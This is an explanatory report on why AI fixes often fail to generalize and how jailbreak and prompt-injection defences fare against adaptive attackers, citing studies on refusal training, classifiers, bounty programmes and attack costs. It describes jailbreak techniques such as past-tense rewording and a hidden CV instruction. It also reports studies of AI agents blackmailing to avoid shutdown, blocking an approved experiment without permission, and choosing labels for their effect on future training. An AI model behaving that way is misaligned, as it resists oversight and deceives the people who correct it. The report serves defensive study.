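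Unlike most researchers who have attacked road-sign recognition, the protesters needed no technical knowledge or access to the software. The same method worked on cars from two companies. The companies couldn't simply remove the response, because stopping is sensible when there is an unexpected object on the bonnet. Waymo has the same problem with the man in Denver who traps its cars.

The construction-zone recall shows that cars can also underreact to cones. A remote assistant could tell a car whether a closure is real, but that advice can be wrong, as it was in the January school-bus incident.

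### Crash rates and incident reports

Waymo's overall safety figures are much better than its record with school buses might suggest. In December 2025, the company said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, describes the record as improving, though with caveats.

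A low crash rate doesn't rule out a serious systematic failure, because an average over all miles can hide poor performance in a rare situation. Suppose a car is ten times safer than a human driver on 99.9% of its miles and ten times more dangerous on the rest. Overall, it would still be about nine times safer. But if the dangerous miles are the ones near school buses, many of the people put at greater risk would be children.

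Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that none of the school-bus incidents had involved a collision and that the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The lack of collisions is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. If one illegal pass in 100 led to a collision, 30 passes would still have a 74% chance of causing none. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require each group's rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in January, which shows that people make illegal passes too, but observations from one street on one morning are not enough to estimate a rate.

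Incident reports can prove that an error exists, help investigators find its cause and show that it has recurred after a patch, but measuring how common it is also requires the number of miles or encounters. Waymo had over 1,500 vehicles in May 2025, according to Carrier Management (2025), and its construction-zone recall a year later covered 3,871. If a fleet grows to two and a half times its size while each car makes an error half as often, incidents still rise by a quarter. Reports also increase when people start looking for a problem, as schools and journalists did after the first video from Atlanta.

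## Does a fix carry over to cases it was not made from?

A fix usually works on new cases of the same kind, but it often works less well on related kinds and can cause errors elsewhere. For example, KataGo's patches stopped familiar ring attacks but left others working. Some fixes for language models have carried over much further, mostly when developers used varied examples and judged the result on several different tests.

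### Four things to measure

In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) say a good repair should correct the known failures, prevent similar ones in future, and leave the model's other performance about as good as before.

Testing a fix therefore takes at least four measurements. Suppose a speech recognizer misrecognizes words spoken in a Glasgow accent, and its developer retrains it on recordings of 20 Glaswegians. The table gives invented results.

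| Speakers | Share of users | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 people in the recordings | Almost none | 30% | 3% |
| Other Glaswegians | 2% | 30% | 9% |
| People with other Scottish accents | 3% | 30% | 24% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 5% | 6% |

The fix removes 90% of the errors on the recordings it was made from, 70% for other Glaswegians and 20% for people with other Scottish accents. But the overall error rate rises from 6.25% to 6.6%, because a small increase in errors for everyone else outweighs these gains. A developer who tested the fix only on the original recordings would not see the smaller gains for other Scottish speakers or the rise in the overall error rate.

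Tanno and colleagues' own method looks for the cause of a failure in the training data. It trains the model a little further on the failed cases, with the correct answers, and checks which of the original training examples the model now fits worse. The score for a training example z is

r(z) = (average log p(z) before) − (average log p(z) after),

where p(z) is the probability the model gives to the example's label, and the average covers many plausible versions of the model. Suppose a photo of a wolf carries the label "dog", and correcting the failures lowers the model's probability for that label from 80% to 40%. The score is then ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive score suggests that the example helped cause the failures, and the method removes its influence without training the model again from the start. Tanno and colleagues report that these repairs generalized and worked better than earlier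 methods. Deleting bad data can't help when the problem is missing data, though, as with the large rings that KataGo hardly ever met in its practice games.

### Noise and shortcuts in images

Early evidence that fixes can be very narrow came from image classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted photos. The networks became better than people at recognizing images with the distortion they had trained on, but did very badly with other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. Training on the first did not make a network robust to the second, even though most people would call both "static."

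An obvious remedy is to train on several kinds of change at once, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried with three kinds of adversarial change in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. No model trained against several kinds resisted each one as well as a model trained against that kind alone. On simple images of handwritten digits, the model trained against all three was only about 50% accurate under attack. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in a simple statistical setting, some trade-off between different kinds of robustness is unavoidable.

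Shortcuts are features that often accompany the right answer but don't determine it, such as the background in a photo of a car. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) showed that when the training images contain several shortcuts, methods that reduce a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. The paper also proposed a method that reduced reliance on several shortcuts without this side effect, so the problem may lie in treating shortcuts one at a time.

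### New wordings of old requests

Language models refuse harmful requests largely because developers train them on examples of refusals. No training set can include every way of phrasing a request, so the refusals have to carry over to new wordings. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) showed that they sometimes fail to do so even when the change is trivial. Rewording 100 harmful requests in the past tense, with up to 20 tries each, raised the share that succeeded against GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, or to 65% according to a second AI judge. The paper cites earlier evidence that refusal training does carry over to other languages, which seems a much larger change. It is therefore hard to predict where such training will stop working.

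Defences against an older attack did little to stop the simple rewording. The older attack, which adds computer-generated text to a request, succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. According to the same judge, the rewording succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. It also succeeded on 56% of requests against R2D2, whose developers had used adversarial training against the older attack.

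Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to refuse 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests. They mixed these examples with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on 50 other requests. They also counted how often it refused harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Harmful requests that succeeded after rewording | Harmless requests refused |
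|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

When the training data included enough refusals, the fix carried over almost perfectly to requests the model hadn't seen, but the model also began to refuse many things it should have answered. Adding more ordinary conversation reduced these unnecessary refusals but weakened the fix. The researchers expect that more data would improve the trade-off. They tested only one kind of rewording, so their results don't show whether the repaired model would have resisted another.

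### One example of each jailbreak

A developer can also retrain a filter that screens incoming requests, instead of the model itself. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only a few successful attacks. They used six published kinds of jailbreak against three models. For each kind, another language model wrote 1,000 similar attacks based on the observed examples, and the researchers used these to update the defence. They then tested it on new harmful requests, using both the original jailbreaks and altered versions that were not used in the update.

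Retraining the filter worked best of the five methods tested. With just one observed example of each jailbreak, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded by an average of 99.6% for the original versions and 93.6% for the altered ones. That left 0.4% of the initial success rate in the first case and 6.4% in the second, a sixteenfold difference that matters when an attacker can easily retry.

In another method, a language model wrote rules that block requests containing certain text patterns. These rules also reduced the success of the original attacks more than fifteenfold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. An attacker can get around a text rule by keeping the idea of an attack and changing its wording. The retrained filter worked better when the researchers generated more attacks from each observed one.

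The altered jailbreaks were variations on attacks that the defender had seen, so these results are weak evidence about entirely new ones. The approach also depends on the developer noticing successful attacks soon after they happen. The retrained filter refused hardly any more harmless requests than before, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably partly because they took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of chats.

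### Patches in plain language

Text rules are narrow partly because they match words, whereas a developer usually understands a failure by its meaning. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) let developers write corrections, or patches, as ordinary sentences. For example, if a model misread the slang in "the tacos were the bomb", a developer could write that food described as "bomb" is good. The model should then apply the patch to the tacos but not to a report about police finding a bomb in a restaurant.

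The system first estimates the probability g that the patch's condition applies. It then combines the answer that takes the patch into account, i, with the model's original answer, m:

final answer = g × i + (1 − g) × m.

Suppose the original model gives a 20% chance that a review is positive, and the patch would raise this to 95%. If the system assigns a 90% probability that the patch applies, the final chance is 87.5%. If it assigns only 5%, the final chance is about 24%, so the patch changes little where it isn't relevant.

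In one test, the patches were instructions for a model to judge restaurant reviews by the food or by the service. On reviews where the two differed, the share of answers matching the patch rose from 52.1% to 79.6%. Where the patch didn't apply, 99.4% of answers stayed the same. On two groups of reviews that the model handled badly, a few patches raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points. Retraining needed as many as 100 labelled examples to match the gains from one to seven patches, and it sometimes introduced new errors.

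This model was small by current standards and needed special training to use patches. The approach also requires someone to describe when the model fails. Nobody can do that for errors with no known pattern, so the approach helps with systematic failures in particular.

### Teaching an AI agent to behave

Failures of judgement are harder to describe than misread slang. In 2025, researchers reported that in fictional scenarios, AI agents from several companies sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this in its own models. The table shows how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

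| Extra training | Amount of training text | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI acts well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI acts well and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

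Training on ten thousand examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situation had surprisingly little effect. Adding the reasons for the behavior helped much more. Conversations in which an AI advised a user worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the AI, had to act.

The difference was clearer on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases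 like the test can be risky, because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem.

They think the failure came mainly from a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, which gave the model little guidance for using tools and acting alone. Adding tool descriptions to the harmful chat requests used in training improved the model's behaviour in the agent scenarios faster, although the model never needed the tools. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

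When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer in the advice conversations to fit its principles better, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The format of the conversations therefore doesn't explain their success. The rewriting may have taught better reasoning, but it may also have improved the answers in other ways. The researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. They also can't rule out that Claude would still take harmful actions on its own in situations their tests missed.

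### New scenarios, new failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later placed agents from six companies in new simulated workplaces and found several new kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic had by then made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0%. But in a new scenario where an agent had ethical objections to an approved experiment, Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both models told the team what they had done, so their interference was much less serious than blackmail or secret sabotage.

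These results show that a perfect score on one set of dilemmas is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. The rates don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures and had refined this scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5.

Lynch and colleagues also tried a plain-language fix on a different failure. They asked models to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The instructions said that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train future models not to behave as the AI had. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its judgements. When the researchers reversed the consequences of the two labels, its error rate fell to 16.7%, so the model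 was evidently choosing labels partly for their effect.

The patch was a stricter definition stating that a refusal counts as non-compliance even when the reasons are ethical. Opus 4.8's wrong labels then fell from 74.4% to 6.7%, and almost all its other labels were correct. Mythos Preview's wrong labels also fell to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it declined to choose. It labelled only about 18% of cases correctly. Declining is better than giving a false label, and Anthropic's principles allow it. But a developer who counted only wrong labels would think the patch had worked equally well on both models.

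### Why one test isn't enough

The clearest evidence on what makes a fix carry over comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the repairs. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They worked on small open models and tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

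(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

The agents then had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards balanced progress. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42.5% but the geometric mean is 20%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks were close to the originals, such as new games from the same collection. Others were quite different. For example, a fix for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, had to work when the model was using tools. The selected methods also reduced misbehaviour in most simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

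Chen and colleagues then had a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team hadn't used, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the other worse by 11.9%. They repeated the experiment with three larger teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the winning methods produced almost no average change on the other tests. The agents, the model and the failure were the same as in the main experiment, so the choice of tests probably explains why the results differed.

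A method that ranks higher on several benchmarks may not do better in an audit. For deception, an auditing program rated the untrained model 7.5 on a ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings lowered the score to 5.4, while the top method lowered it only to 5.7. The results for prompt injection also levelled off near the top of the rankings. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, so they treat this as an open question.

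Tests built by other researchers are particularly useful. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that starts with one example of a failure, invents related categories of cases, trains the model on most of them and keeps some back for testing. On the held-back sycophancy categories, one repaired model failed only 5.3% of the time. On a sycophancy benchmark by other researchers, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The tests differ in content and scoring, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the same kind of repair looks much less effective on the outside benchmark.

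Variety in training and testing is the best-supported predictor of how far a fix will carry over. The evidence for teaching reasons comes mainly from one company's experiments with its own models. There is also little evidence about how long fixes last. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further safety training in a small Claude model, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether theirs would survive extensive training on other tasks. These studies also didn't give an attacker time to examine the finished fix and look for a way around it.

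### What a fix can break

The most common side effect in these studies is that a repaired model refuses too much. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on many jailbreak benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single benchmark, the methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 95% on another, while the methods that passed closed 29% and 43%. In the worst case, a model answered 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

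Repairs can also damage skills unrelated to the failure. In the main experiment, all ten repaired models became worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The researchers' checks missed this because the test was too small to distinguish a drop from chance unless it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. In Zhang and colleagues' study, settings that worked well on one model cut another's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 46% to 12%. To avoid such damage, their agent used ordinary material for 85% of the training, which left little for the repair, and sycophancy fell by only a little over 2 percentage points.

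But fixing one failure doesn't have to make others worse. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Of the 340 versions they scored, 116 improved on all ten, and significant declines on any of them were very rare. This is more encouraging than the results for image classifiers, perhaps because the agents measured every failure from the start. The main trade-off was with helpfulness. The best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6 out of 100, while one that refused too many harmless requests scored 48.0.

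### Why known failures stay unfixed

Developers may leave a known failure alone partly because fixing it can have side effects. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, cite interviews in which practitioners said that after they fixed one problem, the model started failing in unrelated ways. Some avoided or limited updates for this reason. A fix may also need data that is expensive or hard to collect, such as recordings of rare accents. And an update can confuse people who have learned when to trust the old version and cause them to make new mistakes, even if the model is more accurate on average.

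Other software may depend on the model's exact behaviour. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on an examination of deployed systems with millions of users. In these systems, there were programs that relied on a model's outputs following a particular distribution, and there was stored data that only made sense alongside the model version that had produced it. To replace such a model, engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. Attackers could still exploit the old model's flaws during this time, which was often long.

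Evtimov and colleagues recommend keeping the main model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences, which engineers can update quickly when a new attack appears. The retrained filters that Peng's team tested are an example. This approach avoids most of the problems with software that depends on the model, but anyone who gets past the filter can still exploit the original weakness.

### Warning users instead

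A developer who can describe a failure but can't fix it can tell users about it. Cabrera and colleagues tested this with 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a warning whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI often failed. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 cases with a known weakness.

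People who saw the AI's answers and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks, reviews and birds. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, in any task, than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. Unexpectedly, some of the benefit came because people who saw warnings about certain cases tended to rely more on the AI for the rest.

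Warnings helped most when people could work out the right answer themselves. When telling apart two similar kinds of woodpecker, people did well alone, worse when they saw the AI's mostly wrong answers, and well again when those answers came with a warning. With hotel reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the cases they covered. Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared would have been right on 7 of those 10 cases, while the AI was right on 3. Knowing that the AI was probably wrong evidently wasn't enough to make people do this. A warning with instructions on what to do might have worked better.

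Warnings depend on a person having time to act on them, so they offer little protection when an AI agent works alone or a car drives itself. They also work only for systematic failures, because a developer can't warn users about errors that nobody can predict. And attackers can use a public warning to find where the model is weak, much as they use the announcement of a software flaw, but the warning comes without a patch.

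## Do defences hold once attackers adapt to them?

Most published defences for AI models fail once attackers adapt to them, but the best-protected commercial models now take much more time and money to break. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence after that defence is in place.

Tests that use only old attacks make a defence look better than it is. Researchers collected those attacks because they worked on earlier models, and developers of a new defence usually know them and may have trained on them. A real attacker sees which attempts fail and changes them. For example, retrained attackers kept beating KataGo after each patch. A filter that stops 99% of a fixed set of attacks may still have a gap that none of them uses, and an attacker who finds that gap can exploit it repeatedly.

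### The record with images

Attacks on image classifiers often find adversarial examples by following the classifier's gradient, which shows how each small change to an image would affect the answer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to attackers. The classifiers still misclassified adversarial examples, and attackers could find these in other ways.

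Developers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often didn't try hard enough to break them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around 13 defences that had already been tested this way by their developers. No single strategy would have worked on all 13. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on the tester's skill and patience, and a defence that passes may fail against a better attacker.

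### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in language models. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

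Three of the defences added instructions to the prompt. A benchmark's standard attacks succeeded against two of these in as few as 1% of cases, while adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 95%. Another three trained the model on examples of attacks, and the attack success rate against one of them rose from 2% to 96%. Four were filters, and even the most resistant failed in 71% of cases. The remaining two used a check that was meant to be kept secret from attackers. One of these failed in 76% of cases when the attacking program had no information about the check, and in 95% when it had details of how the check worked.

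The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison isn't equal, because hundreds of people can try more ideas than one program, but the participants succeeded even with limited information about the defences.

The defences can still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues gave their programs plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, let them see the filter's confidence score, which a company could hide. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took, so a defence that withstood a cluster of computers for a day would count as broken, just like one that lasted a minute. That difference matters to a criminal deciding whether an attack is worthwhile. The researchers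 themselves recommend filters as a limited protection against unsophisticated attackers.

### What it costs to break a model

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the newer one's, about 40 times as long.

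Part of that increase arose because the expert could use a publicly known jailbreak on the older system but had to find a new one for the newer system. The comparison therefore shows that known attacks no longer worked, but not that new ones had become 40 times harder to find. Stopping known attacks is still valuable, because the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a new one.

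The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and progress on safeguards was uneven. Davies (2025), who leads its red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Openly available models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who downloads an openly available model can switch off its filters, and its developer can't patch the copies.

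In 2026, the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that bypassed its safeguards against malicious hacking, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Hacking and biology have different safeguards, so comparing this result with the earlier seven-hour one doesn't show whether progress has stalled.

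Expert hours also leave out automated work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom program to send one system thousands of prompts until it gave a harmful answer. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Tools like this could reduce the expert time later attacks require.

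In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It used a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques in many ways. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. The cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

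These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort to adapt. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. All the weaknesses FAR.AI found were of known types that other developers already defended against, so the models that were cheapest to break lacked defences that were already available. An attacker who is stopped by one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model.

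### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its attempts to make jailbreaks harder with filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these filters on artificial examples, using a written "constitution" that describes which content is harmful and which is allowed. In the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one filter checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

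Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype defence, and over two months 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the early results promising but report that they later found new weaknesses. The 2025 system also increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real users' requests.

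Cunningham and colleagues compared the older design with three newer ones. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Added computing, compared with the older design | Real requests refused |
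|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| A check on the model's internal activity, then a filter for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

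The newest design had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but participants found only one, which is too few for a reliable comparison. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in the same 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. That difference is less likely to be due to chance, although the questions and prizes changed between some of the tests.

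The reduction in computation is clearer. Checking internal activity adds almost no computation because the model already produces that activity. The check's mistakes also overlapped less with a separate filter's than two separate filters' mistakes overlapped with each other, so combining the check with a filter stopped more attacks. Separately built language models often make overlapping mistakes.

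In about 1,736 hours of attempts, no participant found a universal jailbreak for the newest design. Participants in the bounty programme also hadn't found one for the design that combines a lightweight filter with a stronger one, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If no participant in a bounty programme finds a universal jailbreak, that is therefore weak evidence that better-equipped attackers would fail.

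### Patching one jailbreak at a time

In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the patch, a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless programming requests more often. The 99% figure covers only the technique the filter was built to stop, so it doesn't show how well the filter would resist someone who adapts to it. Anthropic says it's probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

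Anthropic relies partly on a "safety margin" in which its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filters then reaches harmless or borderline material. The company considered the Amazon case an example of this, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks and patches them in repeated rounds. It says it spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and that it reproduces the jailbreaks people report, fixes them and tests again. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated old jailbreaks to check that they still failed. It also ran new automated attacks, which can find ways around a patch that repeating old jailbreaks would miss.

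OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show how much of that large improvement would remain under attacks designed specifically against Astra. Sol resisted FAR.AI's toolkit despite its lower score. The two tests differ, but this suggests that the safeguards around a model can make up for some of its own failures to refuse.

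### A known cause without a complete patch

Developers understand the cause of prompt injection but have no complete fix for it. If an employer asks a language model to assess job applications, for example, an applicant might hide the instruction "recommend this candidate" in a CV, and the model may follow it instead of the employer's instructions.

This resembles SQL injection, in which a database treats text from a user as a command. Gaynor's team removed thousands of such flaws from one application with a single safe function. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. A database can keep commands and data strictly separate, but a language model has no built-in boundary between them because it receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes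 next.

Developers can mark some text as data or train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions. These methods make attacks less likely to work but don't create a strict boundary between data and instructions. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix and warns against products that claim to stop it. David C also advises caution with lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword their prompts to avoid them.

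The test results so far support this view. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, broke every defence against prompt injection they tested. Their paper shows that researchers at all three companies take the problem seriously, though it doesn't represent company policy. In the 2026 competition, participants' attacks sometimes worked even on the most robust model. The problem may not be permanent, since a future kind of model might keep instructions and data apart.

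### Limiting what a deceived system can do

David C recommends designing systems on the assumption that somebody will eventually deceive the model. The danger then depends on what the model can do. An attacker who deceives an assistant that can only summarize emails may get it to write a false summary, but if the assistant has access to a bank account, the attacker may get money.

The limits should come from fixed rules in ordinary software. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose material it is processing. A stranger can't open a company's private files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to open them while it reads a stranger's email. David C also cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich as one of the first major publications on preventing harm through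 a system's design.

Such rules make the assistant less useful. For example, it couldn't pay a genuine invoice that arrived by email unless a person approved the payment. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organization can't accept the remaining risk. Organizations should also record what the model does and investigate failed actions, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

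### Three meanings of success

A defence could succeed by stopping every attack, by making attacks cost more than they gain, or by limiting the damage. Suppose that an attacker spends F to find a working method and uses it N times before the developer patches it. If each use costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each success is worth G to the attacker, the expected profit is

N(pG − c) − F.

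Stopping every attack would mean reducing p to zero, and neither the tests of published defences nor the institute's tests of commercial systems suggest that this is realistic for current language models. A fixed rule can still block a particular action completely, as long as the rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The evidence that defences can raise attackers' costs is better. If a method costs $14,000 to find and each use reliably earns $100 at almost no further cost, the attacker needs 140 uses to break even. If the developer patches it after 50 uses, the attacker loses $9,000. If the method costs only $58 to find, a single use makes a profit. Fast patching therefore helps even when it doesn't stop the next attack. Retrained filters have worked well after only a few observed examples.

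But $14,000 won't deter a government or a terrorist group that values one success at millions. An attacker can also choose the cheapest model that is capable enough. The measured cost increases apply mainly to a few companies' models and to subjects those companies protect heavily.

Limiting the damage reduces G, and attackers can't make up for that by retrying as easily as they can for a low success rate. An assistant with no access to a bank account can't transfer money, however often an attacker deceives it. Containment is therefore the most convincing aim for defences against prompt injection, provided that the limits themselves have no flaws. However, David C's case for it is based on how the systems work, not on measurements of how much harm such limits have prevented.

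Containment is less useful against jailbreaks when the answer itself is harmful. Once a model has told someone how to make a weapon, its developer can't control what that person does with the information. OpenAI tries to place safeguards at several steps on the way to severe harm, so that getting past one isn't enough. As with models that check each other's answers, this helps much less if the same trick gets past every safeguard.

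Both companies therefore judge safeguards partly by the harm they prevent, not by whether anyone gets past them. Anthropic has proposed scoring hacking-related jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easily attackers can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 even if it works every time.

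Grading jailbreaks is more informative than counting them all as equal failures, but a company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to be lenient. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Independent graders would make such judgements easier to trust.

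Making attacks harder may also protect people only for a while. The UK AI Security Institute points out that building a model with any given ability becomes cheaper over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually appear in models with weak safeguards. Strong safeguards on today's leading models can delay this, giving governments and other defenders time to prepare.
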